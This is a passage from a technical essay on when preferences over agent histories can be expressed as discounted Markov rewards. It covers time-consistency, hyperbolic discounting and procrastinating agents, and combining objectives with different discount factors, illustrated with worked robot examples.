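Now let B be the empty history and set its utility to 0. Then t·B is just the step t on its own. With r(t) as the name for its utility, the equation becomes

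u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This is the recursion for the discounted return, except that γ can vary from step to step. For three steps it gives r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃. Conversely, if u follows the recursion, r(t) cancels from the difference u(t·A) − u(t·B), which gives the condition.

The preference determines both the rewards and γ. If lifting a parcel has a utility of 1 and lifting two in a row has a utility of 1.9, then 1 + γ × 1 = 1.9, so γ is 0.9. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that works this way. It sorts single steps and pairs of the same step in a row by preference, then uses break-even lotteries to assign them utilities. For n kinds of step, its running time grows in proportion to n log n.

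Their example for γ = 1 shows how strong the condition is. A fair coin decides whether the robot has history h₁, a busy shift, or h₂, a quiet one. A step t, such as a wait at the lift, comes before one of the two. With γ(t) = 1, the designer has to be indifferent about which shift the wait delays, even if h₁ is far better than h₂. Suppose h₁ has utility 10, h₂ has utility 2, and the wait earns nothing. At γ(t) = 1, the average is 6 whichever shift is delayed. At γ(t) = 0.9, delaying the busy shift gives (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5 and delaying the quiet one gives (10 + 1.8)/2 = 5.9, so the designer should prefer to delay the quiet one.

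### When two steps can change places

The recursion also determines when the order of two neighbouring steps makes no difference. Let x and y have rewards r_x and r_y and discounts γ_x and γ_y, and let the history h follow them. Then

u(x·y·h) = r_x + γ_x r_y + γ_x γ_y u(h)

u(y·x·h) = r_y + γ_y r_x + γ_x γ_y u(h)

The last terms are equal, so the two orders have the same utility only if

r_x(1 − γ_y) = r_y(1 − γ_x)

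If both discounts are the same number below 1, the condition holds only when the rewards are equal, as the earlier swap formula requires. If both are 1, it always holds. If γ_x is 1 and γ_y is lower, it holds only when the reward for x is 0.

When both discounts are below 1, the condition becomes r_x/(1 − γ_x) = r_y/(1 − γ_y). Each side is the utility of repeating one step forever, so the step that would be worth more if repeated forever should come first. For example, suppose delivering a large parcel earns 2 with a discount of 0.8, and delivering a small one earns 1 with a discount of 0.9. Repeating either delivery forever is worth 10, and delivering one of each is worth 2.8 in either order.

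A return is fully order-insensitive if this condition holds for every pair of steps. There are two ways to achieve that. Either every γ(t) is 1, which gives the plain sum, or every reward equals c(1 − γ(t)) for the same constant c. In the latter case the recursion works out to

u(h) = c(1 − the product of all the discounts in h)

and a product doesn't depend on order. With c = 10, a parcel with a discount of 0.9 earns 1, but ten of them are worth only 10(1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 6.5. Each extra parcel adds less than the one before, yet parcels of different sizes can arrive in any order without changing the total. So a goal can involve discounting and still be indifferent to order, provided the discounts vary with the steps in exactly the right way.

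### Weaker and stronger conditions on time

Economists derived discounting from assumptions about preference long before reinforcement learning researchers did. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Silviu Pitis credits Tjalling Koopmans with the first such derivation, in 1960. Koopmans assumed stationarity, which means that if two streams of consumption begin the same way, changing that shared beginning doesn't affect how they compare. He also assumed impatience, which keeps the near future from losing all weight against an infinite future. Under these assumptions, the value of a stream is a discounted sum. Pitis notes that most derivations of this kind leave out uncertainty.

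Pitis ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy, so each option includes uncertainty about outcomes. Besides the conditions on risk, he assumes that the designer is indifferent between policies that produce identical behaviour, and that plans for the rest of the run rank the same before and after the agent commits to its next action. He also assumes that the value of following a policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the value of never switching as n grows. These assumptions lead to a recursion with a separate discount for each state-action pair. Some of these discounts can exceed 1, as long as the product of the discounts still reduces the weight of the future in the long run.

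A single fixed γ can't represent every preference that meets Pitis's conditions. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down but never climb. The low path has a utility of 100, the high path 50 and the middle path 0, and four routes with jumps also have utilities. At γ = 0.9, the rewards that reproduce the utilities of the low path and the jumping routes give the high path −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses the order of the high and middle paths. Pitis proves that every fixed γ below 1 fails in this example.

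He also proves that, for any γ below 1, exactly one set of rewards reproduces both the optimal policy and the values of the best available choices. Rankings may still be reversed, but only among suboptimal policies. This could be serious for an agent that never finds the optimal policy.

Earlier work had concluded that no discount can exceed 1, because utilities are supposed to be bounded. If a step's discount were 2, repeatedly placing that step in front of a good history would double the utility each time, without limit. Pitis replies that the environment may not allow the repetition. For example, a chess player can't move the same pawn to e4 twice, so nobody needs a preference about a game in which that happens for ever.

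*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) adds only one condition to the four about risk. This condition, memorylessness, means that the past never changes the ranking of what could come next from the present state. It gives the same recursion, with a positive multiplier m(t) in place of γ(t). Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness matches their own condition on time if γ can exceed 1. The upper limit of 1 is therefore an extra assumption that doesn't follow from memorylessness.

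To get the plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh strengthen memorylessness to additivity, which means that changing the beginning of a history leaves comparisons unchanged even when that history is only one possible outcome of a larger lottery. Path-obliviousness is a still stronger condition, under which only the starting and final states count. The utility is then the difference between a number for the final state and a number for the starting state. Chess and freestyle swimming fit this condition, but gymnastics and diving do not, because judges score the whole performance.

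| Condition added to the four on risk | Utility of step t followed by history h | Effect of swapping two steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | Unrestricted |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 | None if r_x(1 − m_y) = r_y(1 − m_x) |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 | None if r_x(1 − γ_y) = r_y(1 − γ_x) |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) | None |
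| Path-obliviousness | Number for the final state minus number for the starting state | None |

The table assumes that both orders are possible and involve the same steps, which isn't true of the two ways of loading the heavy box and the glasses.

### A taste for variety

Let x be a delivery to one customer and y a delivery to another. A designer who likes variety prefers y to x after x, and x to y after y. The condition on time gives

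u(x·y) − u(x·x) = γ(x)(u(y) − u(x))

u(y·x) − u(y·y) = γ(y)(u(x) − u(y))

and variety requires both left-hand sides to be positive. If x is better than y on its own, γ(x) has to be negative. If y is better, γ(y) has to be negative. If they are equally good, both left-hand sides are zero and the designer can't care about variety at all.

Allowing negative discounts wouldn't help, because a negative γ(x) reverses every comparison that follows x. After a delivery to the first customer, the designer would also prefer a broken parcel to an intact one. A reward that depends only on the latest delivery can't represent a preference for variety.

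### People who save the best for last

A preference for rewards that improve over time conflicts with a fixed γ in a different way. Ranking the rewards 1, 2, 3 above 3, 2, 1 requires a γ above 1. At γ = 1.1, the two orders have returns of 6.83 and 6.41. But an agent with this γ would also postpone a single positive reward for as long as it could, and its return could grow without limit in an endless task.

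People often want things to improve over time. *Negative Time Preference* reports that most people regard a deteriorating series as close to the worst possible pattern, whatever the events are. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) then tested whether this depends on seeing the events as a series. They asked 95 Harvard undergraduates to choose between free dinners, and 86% preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Of those who preferred the French restaurant, 80% wanted that dinner in one month rather than two. When asked to choose the order of a French and a Greek dinner one month apart, 57% put the Greek dinner first.

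Weights that depend only on the date cannot fit both majorities. Wanting the French dinner sooner implies that the earlier date has the greater weight, and saving it for the later date implies the opposite. If the same students answered both questions, at least 37% of them gave both majority answers.

Discounts that depend on the step can fit the pair. For example, the French dinner could earn 3 with a discount of 0.9, the Greek dinner 1 with no discount, and an ordinary evening 0 with a discount of 0.9. The French dinner alone is then worth 3 if it comes first and 2.7 after an ordinary evening. Greek then French is worth 1 + 3 = 4, and French then Greek is worth 3 + 0.9 = 3.9. On this reading, a fancy dinner reduces the pleasure of whatever follows, which resembles the contrast effects that Loewenstein and Prelec discuss among their explanations.

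The same study found the same pattern when dinner at home replaced the Greek dinner, and this result is harder to accommodate. Most people eat at home on most nights, so "French in one month" and "French in one month, home in two" describe nearly the same future. Anyone who switched was ranking the same two histories differently depending on the description. No utility function on histories can represent such rankings, whether or not it uses a discounted sum.

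Loewenstein and Prelec also asked 48 visitors to a Chicago museum to schedule one weekend with an irritating aunt and one with friends. The number who put the aunt first depended on the gap between the visits.

| Timing of the two weekends | Aunt first | Friends first |
|---|---|---|
| This weekend and next weekend | 43 (90%) | 5 (10%) |
| This weekend and 26 weeks from now | 25 (52%) | 23 (48%) |
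| 26 and 27 weeks from now | 40 (83%) | 8 (17%) |

Putting the aunt first means giving more weight to the later weekend. If the weight rises from each weekend to the next, it must also be higher after 26 weeks. Loewenstein and Prelec read the middle question, about weekends 26 weeks apart, as showing a lower weight, although a narrow majority put the aunt first there as well. The conflict is clearer in individual answers, because at least 10 of the 48 people must have put the aunt first for both pairs of adjacent weekends and the friends first for the distant pair. Date-based weights could fit these answers only if the weights fell somewhere in the weeks nobody asked about.

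A preference for improvement isn't universal. *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* cites research in which most people preferred a rising wage to a falling one with the same total. But *Better is worse, worse is better* reports a small classroom survey about plain money in which an overwhelming majority preferred receiving 300 yuan in 26 weeks and 200 in 52 weeks to receiving the smaller sum first. Money that arrives early can be spent or saved, whereas a dinner has to be enjoyed on the day, so questions about money and questions about dinners may not measure the same preference.

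Wang (2026), in *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting*, proposes that a reward's weight depends on the other rewards in the sequence. The weights add up to 1, larger rewards get more weight, and each added period reduces the weight of the others. Adding a small positive reward at the end of a sequence can therefore lower its value, which is impossible under an ordinary discounted sum. Suppose two rewards have utilities of 3 and 1, the baseline discount is 0.9 per period, and the parameter that controls how strongly weight depends on reward size is 1. The sequence is worth 2.78, and adding a third reward with a utility of 0.1 reduces this to 2.68.

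Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by saying that their theorem is about goals someone could coherently hold, which people may still pursue badly. This defends the theorem, but it doesn't help a designer who gets rewards by asking people to compare runs. If people's answers depend on whether they are shown single events or a whole sequence, no reward function can agree with all of them.

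### Tasks outside the reach of Markov rewards

Some coherent goals also can't be expressed as a Markov reward with a fixed γ. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) let a designer specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a given length. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express when γ is fixed as part of the environment. They also provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists.

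In one type of counterexample, the right choice in one place depends on the choice made elsewhere. Suppose the robot passes through two rooms in turn and puts a parcel on the left or right shelf in each. The designer wants it to use one left shelf and one right shelf, in either order. If left–right and right–left are both optimal, then both shelves are optimal in both rooms, so left–left and right–right are also optimal. The shelf problem has the same structure as the taste for variety, and Bowling and colleagues show that it violates the same condition.

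The standard for success also matters. Suppose every combination is acceptable except right–right. No Markov reward can make the other three combinations equally good and right–right worse. But if those three only have to be better than right–right, a reward of 1 for each left shelf and 0 for each right shelf is enough.

Another type of counterexample is less troubling. A designer might insist on a particular action in a room that the robot never enters. Two policies that differ only in that room produce the same histories, so no reward based on what happens can distinguish them, but the designer seems to lose nothing as a result.

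A designer who only needs one particular policy to come out best can always use a Markov reward, as long as that policy picks a single action in each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a reward of 1 for the policy's chosen action and −1 for any other. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead require the reward to reproduce the designer's whole ranking of policies. They argue that the ranking of imperfect policies matters because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment.

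For tasks with several objectives, they prove that a single reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards does. Suppose the robot serves two customers and the designer judges it by the worse-served one. Serving only the first customer yields expected returns of 4 and 0, serving only the second yields 0 and 4, and dividing its time yields 2 and 2, so the designer prefers the divided service. Any weighted sum places the divided service halfway between the other two policies, so no weighted sum can rank it above both.

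Except in degenerate cases, the same theorem excludes three other common rules: using a second objective only to break ties in the first, counting how many objectives reach a threshold, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum for another. All these objectives share one discount factor, γ. Giving each its own creates a further problem, because the preferred trade-off can then change over time.

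Attitudes to risk are also difficult to express as a discounted sum. A cautious designer might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model such caution with a utility curve that rises more slowly at higher returns. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can replace a return with a curved function of that return when γ is fixed below 1. The order-insensitive return with varying discounts can express such a curve for the undiscounted total. If a step that earns an amount k has a discount of e^(−0.2k), the certain 5 has a utility of 0.63c and the gamble 0.44c, where c is a positive constant, so the agent takes the certain 5.

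This works only for one family of curves. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between 0 and 1, and is penalized for variance in the total. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which is better if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance. The agent can follow that policy only if it remembers the first reward.

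Skalse and Abate also consider requirements about what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to the starting state. Two runs can contain the same events even if the agent could have returned to the start in only one of them. They prove that Markov rewards typically can't express such requirements either.

### Rewards that depend on the past

Many of these failures disappear if the reward can depend on the whole history. Given any utility function u, Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step t after a history h as

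r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

The reward for each step is the utility that the step adds, so the undiscounted rewards for a run add up to the utility of the complete history. Only the four conditions on risk are needed, so on this reading the reward hypothesis also holds for a taste for variety. It still fails for the limit on average breakages and the absolute priority for avoiding injuries, because both violate those conditions.

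Suppose the first delivery earns 1, and each later delivery earns 1 if it goes to a different customer from the one before and 0.5 if it goes to the same customer. If the two customers are X and Y, the order X, Y, X earns 3, and X, X, Y earns 2.5. The plain sum still doesn't depend on the order of the rewards, but rearranging the deliveries changes the rewards themselves.

Rewards that depend on the whole history require memory. With ten kinds of step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of 20 steps, and an agent may never see the same one twice. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning. Bowling and colleagues add that a bounded agent, or even a bounded observer who hands out the rewards, may be unable to compute such rewards.

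Adding a short summary of the past to the state is often enough to make the reward Markov again. This is called state augmentation, and a small state machine can keep the summary up to date. For the variety rule, the summary is just the last customer. With ten customers, this multiplies the number of states by at most eleven, counting the start of the run, when there is no last customer. The robot judged by its worse-served customer needs a larger summary, such as a running total for each customer.

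Pitis gives a general method for building states from histories in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. The method groups two histories into one new state if they end in the same original state and the designer ranks all future plans identically after both. It produces only a few states for the variety rule, but it can also produce infinitely many, even when the original environment has a finite number of states.

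## Why an agent may put off a reward for ever

An agent can prefer collecting a reward to missing it, know how to reach it, and still never collect it. This can happen when the agent doesn't discount, when its planning horizon moves forward with it, when its discount weights fall steeply at first and gently later, or when it has two objectives that each have an ordinary discount factor. Without discounting, there may be no best moment to stop waiting. In the other three cases, the agent always plans to collect the reward soon, but it replans at every step, and each new plan delays the reward again.

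### No best moment to act

Hutter describes an agent that can either wait or act at each step. Waiting earns nothing. If the agent first acts at step k, it receives a reward of (k−1)/k and nothing afterwards. The reward is 0.5 for first acting at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100.

Without discounting, waiting one more step always raises the return. An agent that will run for exactly m steps therefore waits until step m to act, and an agent that plans for an endless run never acts. It receives 0, although it could have come as close to 1 as it liked. Hutter describes this by saying that "immortal agents are lazy". Maximizing the average reward instead doesn't solve the problem, since no single reward affects the average over an endless run.

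Discounting gives the agent a reason to stop waiting. Moving from step k to step k+1 multiplies the reward by k²/(k²−1) and its weight by γ. This raises the discounted return only while γ > 1 − 1/k², or equivalently k < 1/√(1−γ). At γ = 0.95 this limit on k is 4.47, so the agent acts at step 5. Its discounted return is then 0.652, compared with 0.643 at step 4 and 0.645 at step 6.

The limit 1/√(1−γ) is the square root of the effective horizon. This limit is 10 steps at γ = 0.99 and 100 steps at γ = 0.9999, and it grows without bound as γ approaches 1. No single policy is therefore optimal for every γ close to 1, which means this task has no Blackwell-optimal policy. Such a policy is guaranteed to exist only for tasks with finitely many states, and this task has infinitely many because the state has to include the number of steps so far.

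An agent can wait forever even when waiting brings no gain. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 no matter when it acts, as it did for escaping the maze. Without discounting, acting now is worth the same as acting one step later. An agent that always breaks this tie by waiting never acts and never gets the reward, although no single choice to wait looks like a mistake. Discounting or a small penalty for each step removes the tie.

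A fixed end to the run stops the agent from waiting for ever, but the designer may not know when the run will end. Hutter points out that people often decide how long to let a system run by watching how well it does. An agent that expects 1,000 steps and saves its reward for the last one gets nothing if someone stops it after 900.

### A horizon that moves with the agent

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses a similar task, in which acting at step k earns a reward of k/(k+1). Its planner gives full weight to rewards at the current step and the next one, and ignores later rewards.

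| Current step | Reward for acting now | Reward for acting at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

At step 1 the planner decides to wait once and then collect 0.67. At step 2 it plans as far as step 3, so it decides to wait once more and collect 0.75. This repeats at every step, so the planner earns nothing.

A planner that counts only the current step's reward acts immediately and earns 0.5. If the horizon is longer and moves forward with each step, the best time to act is always the last step within it, so the planner keeps waiting and never acts. Extending the moving horizon from one step to a hundred therefore lowers the return from 0.5 to 0. A fixed final step works better. If the planner counts all rewards up to step 10 and none after, it acts at step 10 and earns 0.91. A discounting agent with γ = 0.95 acts at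 step 4.

Programs for games such as chess often search a fixed number of moves ahead, so they also have a moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter say that this rarely seems to cause serious trouble, presumably because most games don't keep offering a slightly larger reward for waiting.

### Which discount schemes are time-consistent

A discount scheme is time-consistent if, in every environment, the plan that is best today is still best when the time comes to carry out its later steps. Temporal γ-indifference implies time consistency when all the discounts are above 0, because adding the same first step to two futures then never changes how the agent ranks them.

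Lattimore and Hutter give an exact test for schemes in which the weights can change as the agent ages. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent gives at step k to a reward at step t. The scheme is time-consistent if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number α such that

d(k, t) = α × d(1, t) for every t from k onward

As time passes, the weights on the remaining rewards may all grow or shrink by the same factor, because this multiplies the value of every plan by that factor and leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. If the ratio of two weights changes, the ranking will change in some environment. Suppose the weight at step 5 is 1.2 times the weight at step 6 when the agent looks ahead from step 1, but twice the weight at step 6 when it looks from step 5. Given a choice between a reward of 1 at step 5 and a reward of 1.5 at step 6, the agent first prefers to wait for the 1.5 and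 later prefers the 1.

In most schemes, a reward's weight depends only on its delay. The test for time consistency then requires the ratio between the weights for delays n and n+1 to be the same for every n, so the weight must be γⁿ. Lattimore and Hutter credit the economist Robert Strotz with proving this in 1955. This includes γ = 1, so a time-consistent agent can still wait forever.

| Scheme | Weight at step k of a reward at step t | Time-consistent? | Steps ahead that hold half the weight |
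|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1 | Yes | Total weight is infinite |
| Fixed final step m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | Yes | Half the steps left |
| Moving horizon of H steps (H at least 2) | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | No | H/2 |
| Geometric | γ^(t−k) | Yes | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t−k)) | No | Total weight is infinite |
| Quadratic in age | 1/(t(t+1)) | Yes | k |
| Power of age | 1/t^(1+ε) | Yes | About (2^(1/ε) − 1)k |

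In the last two rows, the weight depends only on the step number t, not on the agent's current step k. Any fixed list of weights passes the test with α = 1. Under Hutter's quadratic scheme, the horizon grows without any change of plan. The weights from step k onward add up to 1/k, and those from step 2k onward add up to 1/(2k), so half the remaining weight lies within the next k steps. By this measure, the agent looks about 10 steps ahead at step 10 and about 1,000 steps ahead at step 1,000. Hutter compares this with people, who at age k usually don't plan for more than about the next k years.

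Under these weights, an agent that faces Hutter's waiting task from its first step acts at step 2. If the task first arises at step 100, the agent acts on the eighth step of the task, and if it first arises at step 1,000, on the twenty-third. An older agent waits longer, but it always acts eventually and keeps to its original plan. The drawback is that the agent needs to know its own age and may respond differently to the same situation at different ages.

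Raising γ as the agent ages is not time-consistent. An agent with γ = 0.9 plans to take a parcel worth 1 at step 20 rather than wait for one worth 2 at step 30. If its γ has risen to 0.95 by step 20, it waits for the larger parcel instead. A designer can avoid this by raising γ only between training runs and keeping it fixed within each episode.

Small inconsistencies do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter measure the difference between the weights used at two consecutive steps by summing the absolute differences over all later rewards. They prove that the loss from changing plans, judged from step 1, is at most the sum of these differences up to a late step t, plus the difference between the weights used at steps 1 and t, plus the value left after t. Suppose rounding errors cause a difference of one billionth per step, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and almost all the value comes in the first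 1,000 steps. The loss is then at most about two millionths. For the two-step planner, the difference is 1 at every step, so the bound is too large to rule out any loss.

### Hyperbolic discounting

With hyperbolic discounting and κ = 1, a reward after n steps of delay has weight 1/(1+n), so delays of 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps give weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The first step of delay halves the weight, but the tenth reduces the remaining weight by only about 9%.

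An agent with these weights prefers 5 now to 8 one step later, because the 8 is worth 8/2 = 4. If both rewards are three steps further away, their values are 5/4 = 1.25 and 8/5 = 1.6, so the agent prefers the 8. As the two rewards come closer, it keeps preferring the 8 until the 5 is available immediately. With geometric discounting, the three extra steps would multiply both values by γ³, which could not change their order. Lattimore and Hutter mention research in which many people preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but preferred $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

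In this example the reversal makes the agent take a reward too early, but when a negative reward comes before a positive one, the reversal makes the agent delay for ever. Suppose the parcel robot can tidy its storeroom once, which gives a reward of −5 immediately and 14 one step later. All other steps give a reward of 0.

| When the robot tidies | Discounted cost | Discounted benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
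| Now | −5.00 | 7.00 | 2.00 |
| Next step | −2.50 | 4.67 | 2.17 |
| In two steps | −1.67 | 3.50 | 1.83 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot's best plan is to tidy at the next step. When that step arrives, the table looks the same, so the robot puts the job off again. It never tidies and earns 0, although tidying at any time would have been better. A geometric discounter never does this, because it values tidying now at −5 + 14γ and each step of delay multiplies that value by γ. If γ is above 0.36, it tidies immediately, and if γ is lower, it never plans to tidy.

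Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) describe a simulated agent as "eternally procrastinating" in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. The agent knew its small environment completely and chose actions by searching up to ten steps ahead. At each of 200 steps, it could take a reward of 4 or move one step towards a reward of 1,000, which required six such moves in a row. Always heading for the large reward earned 33,000 in total, and always taking the small one earned 792. With hyperbolic discounting at one setting, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward now and then make the six moves to the large one. It never made the first of those moves and finished with 792.

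Lamont and colleagues tried eleven values of κ, and this happened at only one of them. At the other ten, the agent consistently pursued either the small reward or the large one. They also report more patience at higher κ, where their formula implies less, so the particular value means little. The recorded plans are better evidence. Geometric discounting produced no changes of plan at any γ from 0.1 to 1, although at 0.5 the agent wavered between the two rewards, which they attribute to inaccuracy in the search.

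They also tested weights of 1/t^1.01, which depend on the agent's age. The agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then pursued a mix of small and large rewards, and finally pursued only the large one. It never departed from a plan, but being short-sighted early on reduced its total reward to 15,412.

A simpler approximation of the hyperbolic curve, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, can also cause endless delay. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits it to David Laibson. It uses the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, so each step of delay after the first multiplies the weight by the same δ. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, tidying the storeroom now is worth 1.30, tidying it at the next step is worth 3.42, and tidying it a step later is worth 3.08. The robot again plans to tidy at the next step and never does, because of the extra drop in weight between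 the present and everything later.

### Agents that anticipate their own reversals

When preferences change over time, "optimal" no longer has a single meaning. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define three kinds of policy to replace the optimal one. A resolute policy keeps to the plan that was best at the start. A naive policy takes the first step of whatever plan looks best now, even if it will not follow the rest. A sophisticated policy takes the best action given what it will do later.

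One example is a gym membership, where a reward n steps away is weighted by 1/(1+n). Buying the membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, and going straight home is worth 0. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better. The resolute agent buys the membership and exercises anyway. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it doesn't buy. The naive agent buys the membership and then goes home, and gets −1, the worst result of the three.

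With geometric discounting, all three policies are the same as the ordinary optimal policy. With other weights, a sophisticated agent avoids the wasted membership but still loses a plan worth 1. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent aware of its own inconsistency may gain by paying to commit itself in advance. Here it would pay anything up to 1 for a membership that forces it to exercise.

A sophisticated robot also does better in the storeroom. Suppose it has a last chance to tidy. Tidying then is worth 2 and not tidying is worth 0, so it will tidy. One step earlier, it knows this and waits, because tidying at the next step is worth 2.17. Two steps before the last chance, it knows that if it waits, it will wait again at the next step. Tidying after two steps is worth only 1.83, so it tidies immediately. The same reasoning applies to earlier steps, so the robot never waits more than one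 step, while a naive robot with the same deadline puts the job off until the end.

Without a deadline, neither always tidying nor never tidying is a sophisticated rule. If the robot will tidy at the next opportunity, it prefers to wait now, and if it will never tidy later, it prefers to tidy now. Tidying with a probability of about 0.65 at each step solves the problem, because the robot is then indifferent between tidying and waiting. Lattimore and Hutter treat this kind of problem as a game between the agent's present and future selves. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) examines when equilibria of such games exist and how to compute them if the agent also gets a bonus for choosing randomly.

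These distinctions also matter when inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. An observer who assumes geometric discounting might conclude that the naive agent places little value on fitness. Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent discounts non-geometrically, an observer generally can't learn enough about its rewards from its behaviour alone to determine which policy would be best under geometric discounting.

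### How several discount factors make a hyperbola

Averaging geometric discounts can produce a hyperbolic one. If γ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average weight after n steps is

∫₀¹ γⁿ dγ = 1/(1+n)

An example with two discount factors is enough to show why the agent becomes more patient at longer delays. The average of 0.5ⁿ and 0.9ⁿ falls by 30% in the first step of delay, but by only 10% between delays of 10 and 11 steps. By then, 0.5ⁿ is almost zero, so the average falls at nearly the same rate as 0.9ⁿ.

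*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) bases its method on a version of this result by the biologist Peter Sozou. A known, constant risk that the run will stop is equivalent to geometric discounting, but an agent that doesn't know the risk has to average over the possible values. If the risk rate is exponentially distributed with mean κ, the average chance that the run lasts to time t is 1/(1+κt).

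This argument justifies hyperbolic weights at the start of a run, but it doesn't by itself justify changing plans. An agent that survives for three steps has evidence that the risk is low. With κ = 1, its chance of surviving one more step is now (1/5)/(1/4) = 0.8, up from 0.5 at the start. If it can take 5 now or 8 one step later, it values the 8 at 6.4 and still prefers it, as it did at the start. The agent reverses its preference only if it forgets this evidence or if each new decision begins with a fresh, unknown risk.

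Fedus and colleagues built a hyperbolic agent by training one neural network to estimate action values for many discount factors at once, each by ordinary Q-learning, and combining the estimates in a weighted sum. They also found that learning values for many discount factors together often improved Rainbow, a strong Atari agent, even without hyperbolic discounting. That improvement concerns how well the network learns, so it isn't evidence that hyperbolic preferences are better.

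Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, object that this agent uses the same policy at every step, although the best plan, as judged from the start, generally depends on how much time has passed. In their version, the discount for the next step depends on the current step number t. For weights of 1/(1+t), this discount rises from 1/2 at t = 0 to 10/11 at t = 9. The agent so discounted carries out its original plan, as a resolute policy does. They report that their agent reached high returns faster than the earlier method in a simple environment and performed better on Atari games.

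The next-step discount approaches 1 as t grows, so the recursion no longer shrinks errors by a fixed proportion. Moghimi and colleagues therefore work backwards from a known final step. For endless tasks, they use the general weights up to a planning horizon and geometric discounting after that.

Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting can make an agent choose either a nearer or a more distant reward. In a grid with six possible targets, an agent that considers only the average outcome chooses the second-nearest target with exponential discounting at γ = 0.8, and the nearest with hyperbolic weights of 1/(1+n), where n is the number of steps. A moderately risk-averse agent switches from the third-nearest target to the fifth. Hyperbolic weights fall faster than 0.8ⁿ at first and more slowly after a few steps, which favours both the nearest gamble and distant, safer rewards.

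*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues this work and also draws on neuroscience, including evidence that dopamine signals in different parts of the striatum reflect different reward horizons.

### Work, play and different discount factors

An agent can also have separate objectives, each with its own rewards and discount factor. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which the agent either works or plays at each step. Playing earns a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working earns a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of its two discounted returns.

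| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

Playing today earns 0.5 and reduces the value of work by 0.3, so it is worthwhile. Judged from today, playing tomorrow as well adds only 0.25 and reduces the value of work by another 0.27, so the best plan is to play once and then work. But tomorrow the agent values immediate play at 0.5 again. If it recalculates at every step, it plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

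Each objective is time-consistent on its own, but adding them with the same weights at every step can make the combined objective inconsistent. An agent that serves several people can face the same problem. Pitis gives the example of a household robot working for a couple, Alice and Bob, who may not be equally patient.

### Why no fixed combination works

Pitis proves that certain reasonable requirements on a combined preference can't all hold. He calls the people or objectives that the agent serves its principals. The requirements are:

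- The combined preference meets the same four conditions on risk that lead to expected utility, as does each principal's preference.
- It is time-consistent, again like each principal's preference. Today's ranking of two plans for tomorrow is the same as tomorrow's ranking.
- If every principal is indifferent between two options, so is the combined preference. This condition is called Pareto indifference.
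- The method of combining preferences has to work for any principals, including principals with different discount factors.
- No principal is irrelevant. For each one, some change in that principal's preference would change the combined preference.

There must also be at least three policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two. The proof assumes that the combined preference depends on the current state and the future, but not on the past.

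The conditions on risk and time consistency imply a recursion for each principal's value and for the combined value. For a given first step, let γ₁ and γ₂ be the discounts for two principals and γ_c the discount for the combination. The conditions on risk and Pareto indifference imply, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, that the combined value is a weighted sum of the principals' values plus a constant, with the same weights w₁ and w₂ everywhere. The last requirement in the list ensures that neither weight is zero.

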